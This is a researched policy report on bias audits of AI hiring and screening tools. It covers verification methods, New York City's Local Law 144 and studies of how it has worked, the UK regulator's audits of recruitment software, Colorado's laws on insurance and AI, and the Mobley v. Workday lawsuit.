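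The idea is useful because employers can rarely review every rejection by hand. In the paper's main test, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score would have found 55% of the applicants who had lost out. But the test used census data on income and a simple model that the researcher built with sex and race as direct inputs. CV tools rarely have such fields to change. The researcher also defined a biased decision as one that changes when the applicant is re-scored, so it is unsurprising that re-scoring detects these decisions well. The explanations are even less reliable. In the example, the three listed factors add up to about 21 points, but the score changed by 38.

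Even after the researcher corrected every flagged decision, the impact ratio for women rose only from 0.08 to 0.45, because education and working hours also differed between the sexes.

### When the tool has several suppliers

An employer might license a screening tool from a start-up that sends each CV to a language model run by a third company. The employer sees the scores, and the start-up sees its own instructions and the model's answers. Neither can inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or the data used to train it. The model's developer could inspect both, but it doesn't know which applicants the employer interviewed.

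The start-up can still run paired tests on the complete product. If it finds a gap, it can change the model's instructions or switch to another model and see whether the gap shrinks. Either change may fix the problem without revealing its cause. If the start-up uses an open model instead, it can examine the internals and try the kind of repair that Karvonen and Marks made, though the open model may be weaker.

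The employer can also introduce bias without knowing it. Pasting its company description into the tool may create a gap that was absent when the start-up tested the product with generic text. Employers should therefore ask for the right to submit test cases through their own accounts, with their own settings.

### The recruiter who reads the score

Hiring decisions can be unfair even when the tool's scores are fair. If recruiters overrule low scores for men but accept them for women, they create a gap that testing the software won't reveal. Recruiters can also follow biased recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose evenly between racial groups on their own, but followed a biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time when they saw them. An employer that relies on human review as a safeguard should check how often its reviewers disagree with the tool,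 and for which applicants.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing recruiters who work alone, those who see a score, and those who see a score with reasons, and checking whether recruiters defer to the tool more for some groups of applicants. Ordinary workplace records are harder to interpret. At the recruitment service in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations, partly based on how hard the job seemed to fill. A difference between jobs where they looked and jobs where they didn't might therefore come from the jobs themselves. An employer can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which recruiters see the score for each vacancy.

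### Is the audited model the one in use?

A system may behave differently under audit than in use, so an auditor needs evidence that connects her tests to real decisions.

The simplest approach is to sample live decisions. The auditor picks recent applications at random, submits them to the version she tested, and compares the scores with those the applicants received. If the company had handled 2% of applicants differently, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. She would have to allow for the normal variation in a language model's answers, and she might miss small differences. Sampling also depends on a complete log, because she can't draw an application that the company has left out.

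A company can set up its log so that later changes are detectable. For each entry, software calculates a short digital fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, and the company regularly deposits the latest one with an outsider. If someone alters an old entry, the recalculated fingerprints will no longer match the deposited ones. The fingerprints can't show whether the original log was true or complete. The auditor can check for missing applicants by comparing the log with the confirmation emails that the company sent.

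A company can go further by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights at the time of the audit. It can later use a cryptographic proof to show that the model with that fingerprint produced a particular score from a particular application, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the score, which is manageable for a small credit scorecard but difficult for a large language model. A secure chip that signs a statement of which software it is running takes less computing, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In a chain of suppliers, only the company that runs the model can provide either kind of evidence, so the start-up and the employer would need its cooperation.

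Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't show that the software read the CV correctly, or that the employer used the same instructions and cut-off as in the audit, unless it covers those too. It also can't show what the recruiter did with the score. If the audited model underrates women, the proof only confirms that the company is still using that model.

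## What has New York City's audit law shown?

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary or will become compulsory only in 2027, but New York City has required one of them, the comparison of selection rates, since 5 July 2023. Researchers have since searched hundreds of employers' websites for the results and analysed every audit they could find, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

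### What employers have to do

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only on these conditions:

- An auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
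- Information about the audit is publicly available.
- The employer has notified the candidates or employees concerned.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law does not limit it to that. An auditor could also check results by age, or whether the tool picks good employees. Few auditors have done either. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only the required groups.

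The notice must name the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by asking for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

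The law requires employers to publish their impact ratios, even a ratio of 1, but sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its duties under the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. The law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement, so the real maximum is unclear. Rejected applicants can't sue under the law.

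### Which tools count?

The law covers software whose score, ranking or similar output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, DCWP's final rule limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

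Suppose an employer gives a screening score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and a skills test 25%. The law covers the score. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer covers the score, even though the software is the same and may change nearly as many decisions. Few recruiters write down weights like these, so an outsider can't check whether the law covers an employer's score.

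Many screening tools should fall within the definition anyway. If software rejects the lowest-scoring half of applicants before anyone reads their CVs, the employer is relying on the score alone to reject them. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and many interpret it in their own favor. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), from an accountants' association, quotes the co-founder of an audit firm on the usual argument, which is that the tool isn't covered because it doesn't *entirely* replace human judgment. That argument misreads the rule, which also covers tools that a recruiter weighs more heavily than any other factor.

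The audit requirement narrowed while DCWP was writing the rules. NYSSCPA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the original proposal would have made employers audit most automated hiring tools. The City Council had passed the law in late 2021. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023) records a first draft of the rules in September 2022, a hearing in November and a second draft in December. A second hearing followed in January 2023, according to CIO Dive, and DCWP made further changes before it issued the final rule that April. It also postponed enforcement from January to April, and then to July.

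In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues analysed the public comments on the rules and interviewed auditors. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the study found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. The definition's weakness is that it depends on how an employer uses a tool, which only the employer knows. Some limit is still necessary, because it would be wasteful to audit software with no real influence on decisions.

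### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students had found and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
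|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The 5% figure is probably too high for employers in general. Most of the sample came from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, but the researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search. Those additions could account for more than half of the 18. On the other hand, the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

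The study doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has hidden or chosen not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to.

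The employers' replies show how much compliance depends on their own reading of the law. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it uses automated tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer had published an audit on its website with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered, so a published audit doesn't prove that the employer thinks it needs one.

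Finding the audits was hard even for people with training. Students who failed to find one clicked through an average of 19 pages before giving up. Less than a third of the documents students flagged as possible audits were the right kind, because websites also carried privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits. Professional searchers had trouble too. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that a search helped by tips from lawyers and auditors had found five companies' results. Wright and colleagues had collected 14 employers' reports a month earlier.

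An applicant who did find an audit would have struggled to use it. None of the reports included enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply, and the law did not require even an explanation that a lower ratio means a larger gap. A Black applicant who saw that a tool had a ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants would also want to know whether the ratio is higher or lower when the employer's recruiters work without the tool, but no law requires employers to publish that.

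### Do employers hide bad results?

The 18 employers had published 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. According to Wright and colleagues, however, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer has a reason not to publish an unfavorable audit. A published ratio of 0.7 does not violate Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence of discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines. Publishing the audit does not protect the employer from liability. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may have removed the audit because it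 had stopped using the tool.

This is good evidence that some employers withhold results, but it doesn't show how many do. Later audits show that many employers were willing to publish low ratios.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits because a report can cover several tools or jobs. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. This gap suggests that companies are avoiding the law, but doesn't prove it, because such software doesn't always score applicants.

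| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| Date the employer first used the tool not found | 86% |
| Job or position not identified | 62% |

Much of the difference between the 53% and the nine low ratios out of 386 comes from what each study counted. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one low ratio. Ratios within an audit are related, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that many audits can include a low ratio even when few ratios are low.

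All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women. When Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at each set of results (by sex, by race or by both combined), 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, the group that did worst and the group it was compared with both varied, with no clear pattern. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since the groups that combine race and sex are often tiny.

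A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. Such ratios usually appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. An auditor who leaves out the small group as a comparison reports 0.84 for Black applicants and 1.2 for the small group, while one who includes it reports 0.70 for Black applicants. Leaving it out may be the better choice if the group has only five members, but two vendors' audits may not be comparable if their auditors chose differently.

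Missing data were a bigger problem. Several audits lacked race or sex data for well over half of applicants. Of the published ratios, 70% could have been below 0.8 under the widest assumption about these applicants, and 28% under a milder one, so readers can't rely on those ratios to rule out a large gap.

### Audits of random numbers, and the same audit twice

Of the 44 reports, 33 used records of real applicants and seven used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell what the other four used.

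Some of the test data had nothing to do with the tool. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. Random scores give every large group an impact ratio close to 1, so such an audit would give the same result whether the tool was fair or biased. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Some audits that used real records appeared to share the same underlying analyses. This was true of some results posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because the reports contain no indication that another employer has published the same numbers. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits in which they found duplicates.

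This may be lawful. Employers can pool their records, so an airline and a bank whose applicants are in the same pool may both publish the result. Wright and colleagues argue instead that each employer must publish a unique report, since each has to contribute its own data. Either way, someone applying to the airline learns only how the tool treated applicants to several companies combined.

The yearly requirement has not produced a usable series of results either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Employers that had stopped using a tool would not have needed a new report, but readers can rarely tell from the reports whether this was the reason. Some of the new audits seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers, readers also couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of a new model or new applicants.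 Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

Companies still drew confident conclusions from this material. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another report, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

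### Who checked the auditors?

DCWP could have challenged reports like these. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller concluded that the system was "ineffective".

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells bias audits and carried out the ones containing duplicates, but DLA Piper gives the same figures. Nobody has yet proved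 any of the 17 violations, but such a large gap between two readings of the same documents suggests that DCWP had read them superficially. Its staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The choice of companies mattered even more, because DCWP had taken the 32 from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review therefore left out every employer that had failed to publish a required audit, which is the most basic breach of the law.

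For those employers, the agency relied on complaints and received almost none. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, puts the total at two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, which would be nine calls if the blog is right that they made 12. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

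Better call handling would have a limited effect, because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know that software scored her application and so doesn't know to complain. Complaints are therefore least likely against employers that ignore the law altogether.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Limited resources are a reasonable explanation from an agency that also polices wages and consumer fraud, but the lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because the agency had not looked at employers without published audits and few complaints could reach it.

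Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it may look at some of them.

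The law does not seem to have prevented DCWP from enforcing it more actively. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed but rarely used, although Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative.

### What changed in 2026?

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, in January 2026, weeks after the Comptroller's report. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the agency's first cases under him, none of which was about a bias audit. DCWP sued a delivery company over couriers' pay, reached a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms, and won a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment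 agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees.

Hiring software has since become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, a week after setting out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, says algorithmic decision-making is one of the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. DCWP now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The proposed rules that WilmerHale lists cover hidden fees and AI chatbots.

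A well-funded agency with data analysts could do what DCWP declined to do in 2025. For example, it could pick 100 large employers at random, ask each which tools it uses to screen applicants and how it weighs the scores, and publish the share that should have had an audit. That would give New York its first estimate of non-compliance. But law firms have a commercial interest in warning of tougher enforcement, and Levine's priorities are statements of intent rather than evidence that the agency has acted on hiring tools.

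### Has the law changed hiring?

Defenders of the law can point to audits and a public dataset of results that didn't exist before it. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms and 22 vendors in the published reports, and one firm told the Wall Street Journal that it had audited tools for a few dozen vendors. Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of bias audits comes from these reports. Wright and colleagues severely criticize the law's design, but they think its most promising effect is inside companies. To get an audit, an employer has to find out which tools it uses, record their outcomes and discuss whether it needs the tools.

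That effect could be real even where the public sees nothing. An employer that receives a bad audit, keeps it secret and replaces the tool has broken the law, but its applicants may be better off. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that hides a bad audit and changes nothing.

The evidence that employers avoided the law is stronger than the evidence that it helped applicants. The evidence of avoidance comes from groups with different interests: auditors who lost publicity for their work, employers who explained why the law didn't apply to them, and researchers who searched for documents and mostly didn't find them. The main evidence that practice changed is one company's statement that it had stopped using the tools in New York. Even that change might not help applicants, since the recruiters who replaced the software could be more biased.

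None of these studies measured whether the law changed who gets interviewed or hired. Wright and colleagues argue that no one can find out from the published information, because it covers an unknown share of the tools in use and employers chose whether to provide it. If the average published ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90, the tools might have improved, or employers with low ratios might have stopped publishing.

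A better study would need hiring records from before and after July 2023, including from employers that never published an audit. It could compare the same companies' offices on either side of the city boundary. Suppose the ratio of women's interview rate to men's rose from 0.80 to 0.86 in the New York offices and from 0.80 to 0.85 in the New Jersey offices. Most of the improvement would then have happened without the law. The comparison might understate the law's effect if companies replaced a bad tool in all their offices at once, but it would still be more informative than the published ratios.

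The changes the researchers propose would make such a study easier. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and they want the agency to keep every report in one public, machine-readable archive with the tool's version number. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The EU's AI Act comes closer to that scope than New York's law does, and its public database should make documents easier to find. But no employer in the EU will have to publish its selection rates, so researchers there may learn less about who was rejected.

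## What have regulators and courts found elsewhere?

New York relies on employers to publish results that may embarrass them, but other places have tried different ways of finding faults in these systems. Britain's data protection regulator inspected suppliers of recruitment software, Colorado passed a law meant to make insurers test their models for discrimination, and rejected job applicants are suing the software company Workday in a federal court in California.

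### Inside Britain's recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools searched databases for candidates, while others scored CVs, interview answers or performance in online games. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) sets out the findings without naming the companies. The audits did not cover emotion detection in videos or generative AI, so the findings may not hold for tools that run on large language models.

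All the suppliers took part voluntarily. The auditors read their policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed technical and privacy staff. The published method doesn't include running the tools or calculating selection rates from the suppliers' logs. The auditors could therefore learn whether and how a supplier tested for bias, but could do little to verify the results.

Reading documents and asking questions still exposed serious faults. Several suppliers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check their tools for bias. Candidates often did not know this. The suppliers could guess only gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "Asian". Suppose a tool selects 45% of white applicants, 50% of Indian applicants and 30% of Bangladeshi applicants. If equal numbers of Indian and Bangladeshi people apply, the supplier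 sees a 40% rate for Asian applicants and an impact ratio of 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. With separate categories, the ratio for Bangladeshi applicants would be 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

The ICO concluded that inferred data are not accurate enough for monitoring bias, and that using them this way therefore breaches data protection law. It suggested asking candidates directly, in an optional survey after the recruitment process. Applicants could then reply without fearing that their answers would count against them, but people who have just been rejected have little reason to reply.

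One supplier built a database of profiles from job networking sites and data vendors, and let recruiters filter people in or out by the gender and ethnicity it had inferred for them. The supplier had not tested its search tool for bias itself. An outside organisation had, but only with artificial data. A customer who saw only that test result would not have learned that recruiters could use the product to exclude an ethnic group.

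Suppliers usually checked accuracy before launch, against targets they had set themselves. One had no planned test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random", a standard that an AUC of 0.51 would meet. That tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change, and the regulator warned that the standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions on its own. Another supplier's tool predicted whether a recruiter would move a candidate to the next stage, so it could achieve perfect accuracy by copying recruiters' decisions, including their prejudices.

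Many suppliers used the US four-fifths rule as a minimum standard when checking for bias. Suppliers that didn't compare groups usually relied on removing demographic details and obvious proxies from the input, though the rest of a CV can still reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity.

### What happened after the audits

The auditors made 296 recommendations. Suppliers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The regulator later followed up with suppliers that still had significant risks, and wrote in its report that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. In a press statement, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the recommended actions "were implemented", but the same statement quotes an audited company that was still "actively working" on them. The report's more cautious wording is probably accurate.

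Because the regulator didn't name the suppliers, an employer that uses one of these tools can't tell whether its own supplier offered the ethnicity filter. Anonymity may have been necessary to get suppliers to cooperate, but it also protected those with the worst faults, to the detriment of their customers and job seekers. The suppliers that gave feedback seem to have been satisfied with the audits, rating them at least 9 out of 10 on every measure the regulator reported.

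ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is based on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, not on an audit or investigation. It found that many of these employers were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, often without realising it. This matters more now because a 2025 law made it easier for UK companies to automate decisions fully, as ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) explains.

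In one example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 applicants would take a recruiter more than 800 hours, which helps explain why employers reject applicants on the score alone.

ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the same report, adds that many employers had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair or led to discrimination, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. The ICO did not examine outcomes either. It also treats yes-or-no screening questions, such as whether an applicant has a required qualification, as fixed rules rather than automated decisions. An employer could exclude many capable people with a badly chosen question, and the legal safeguards for automated decisions would not apply.

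### Colorado's unfinished test for insurers

Life insurers, like lenders, use data and models to judge applicants whose race they often don't know. A 2021 Colorado law aims to prevent unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other characteristics when insurers use outside consumer data or models built on it. The law applies to life, car, home and health insurance, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023). The Division began with life insurers. Its regulation on how they must govern their use of data and models took effect in November 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Colorado Regulators Approve Life Insurance AI Rules* (2023).

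Rules on measurement were supposed to follow. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) describes a Colorado Division of Insurance draft that would have required life insurers to test their underwriting data and models for unfairly discriminatory outcomes. The draft defined a method for estimating race that uses first names in addition to the surnames and addresses US lenders use.

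Colorado was therefore planning to rely on the kind of estimate that the British regulator considers inadequate. Both regulators have a point, because a recruiter can ask candidates for their ethnicity and usually should, while an insurer with years of records and no data on race can't easily go back and ask. For the insurer, a rough ratio with a margin of error is better than none.

A regulator that prescribes a test also has to decide which differences between applicants to adjust for. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, but the gap disappears when the tester compares people with similar credit histories. The insurer's model passes if the rules tell insurers to adjust for credit history. But if credit history is one of the outside data sources lawmakers were worried about, the adjustment hides the effect they wanted to find.

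The Colorado Division of Insurance did not settle these questions before life insurers had to describe their testing in their first annual reports, due on 1 December 2024. Insurers asked what to write, since there was no prescribed test, and the Division responded in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. A later version waives the requirement for life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules, so none of them has to report a result until then, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The governance rules still apply, so Colorado, like the EU with its first AI standard, has regulated how companies organise themselves before regulating what their models do.

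### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado has also dropped a much broader assessment requirement for AI systems before any company had to comply with it. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. Lawmakers postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

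Colorado's new law does not require impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that it imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin attributes the change to concern about overregulation and cites the EU's decision to delay its AI Act as another sign of the same concern.

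The remaining duties apply when automated technology "materially influence[s]" an important decision about a consumer. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to work out which of their tools for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management the law covers, and which notices, records and reviews they will need. Companies must tell people that they use the technology. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC also warns that the law exempts many industries likely to use such technology, so a lender first has to check whether it is exempt.

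Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. An applicant will be able to correct a wrong employment date, but she won't learn whether the tool underrates women. If the attorney general suspects that it does, the company may have no test results to provide.

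### Does testing help an employer in court?

Illinois doesn't require an audit either. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). They also may not use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and must tell employees when they use AI, though the state has postponed its rules on how to give this notice. An employer can therefore meet its procedural duties without testing its AI and still be liable for a discriminatory effect it doesn't know about.

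California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers a reason to audit their tools for bias but don't require it. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or the lack of such evidence, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, as are the quality of the tests, how recent they were and what the employer did about the results. Separate California privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, require many businesses to write a risk assessment before using automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about jobs and loans. In the assessment, businesses weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, but they don't need an outside auditor to examine the tool's results.

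Connecticut will follow a similar approach from October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, employers there won't be able to defend a discriminatory decision by pointing out that they used an automated tool, but courts may consider evidence that they tested it for bias.

Rules like these can also discourage testing. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.7 and replaces the tool has useful evidence of its good intentions. But if it keeps using the tool, it has produced evidence that a plaintiff can use, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to test. California's rule reduces this problem, because a failure to test can also count against the employer.

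### Mobley v. Workday

Many employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. In a case that began in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommendation system discriminated against him and others because of race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 have joined him. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview.

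A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination on its own. An applicant with a 2% chance of an interview for each job has about a 13% chance of getting none from 100 applications, so in a large pool of job seekers, many will get no interviews even if the software is fair. To show discrimination, the plaintiffs need to compare the results of older and younger applicants, and Workday and its customers have those records.

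The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* also had to explain why Workday should be liable when its customers did the hiring. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let an amended one go ahead (Holland & Knight, 2025). It allowed his argument that Workday acts as the employers' agent to proceed, partly to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage and cited guidance that it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, which leaves more of these cases to private plaintiffs.

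On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary permission for a nationwide opt-in collective action on the age claim. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's) reports that the proposed group is people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, for example if a tool trains itself on each employer's workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge rejected this and accepted that using the system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could count as a single policy. Workday's objection has some statistical merit, because pooling data across employers can hide or create a gap, and the company may well raise it again.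 Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this first stage is low, and the court will look harder at the evidence if the defendant later asks it to break up the group.

People had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit against Workday (Wiggins Childs, *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, 2026). That June, the judge refused to dismiss some of the other claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026), including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" for a company based there (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). None of these rulings decides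 whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. Mobley's lawyers could ask for applicants' scores, the history of model versions, Workday's unpublished bias tests, and staff messages about the results. New York's published audits contain none of this, and nearly all of them leave out age, the main subject of this case.

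The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California can limit what Workday has to reveal. In its *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court acknowledged that disclosing Workday's customer list could harm the company, even if the list didn't show which customers had switched on AI features. It therefore proposed that people who want to join the lawsuit enter the names of the employers they applied to. Under the court's procedure, an outside administrator then checks whether they are eligible. Someone who applied for hundreds of jobs over five years may struggle to remember them all, and probably never knew which employers used the AI features.

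Courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive evidence confidential, and if the parties settle, the most informative documents may never become public.

### Access, coverage, speed and publicity

| | British inspections | Colorado's insurance tests | Mobley v. Workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents and staff | Insurers' own records, with race estimated | Potentially scores, internal tests and messages |
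| Coverage | Suppliers that volunteered | Every life insurer in the state, if the draft becomes a rule | One vendor and many employers, mainly on age |
| Speed | 15 months from the first audits to the report | Law passed in 2021; insurers still waiting for testing rules when the regulator amended its bulletin | More than three years without a ruling on whether the tools discriminate |
| What the public learns | Types of fault, without names | No results under the waiver | Court rulings, and whatever evidence the court does not keep confidential |

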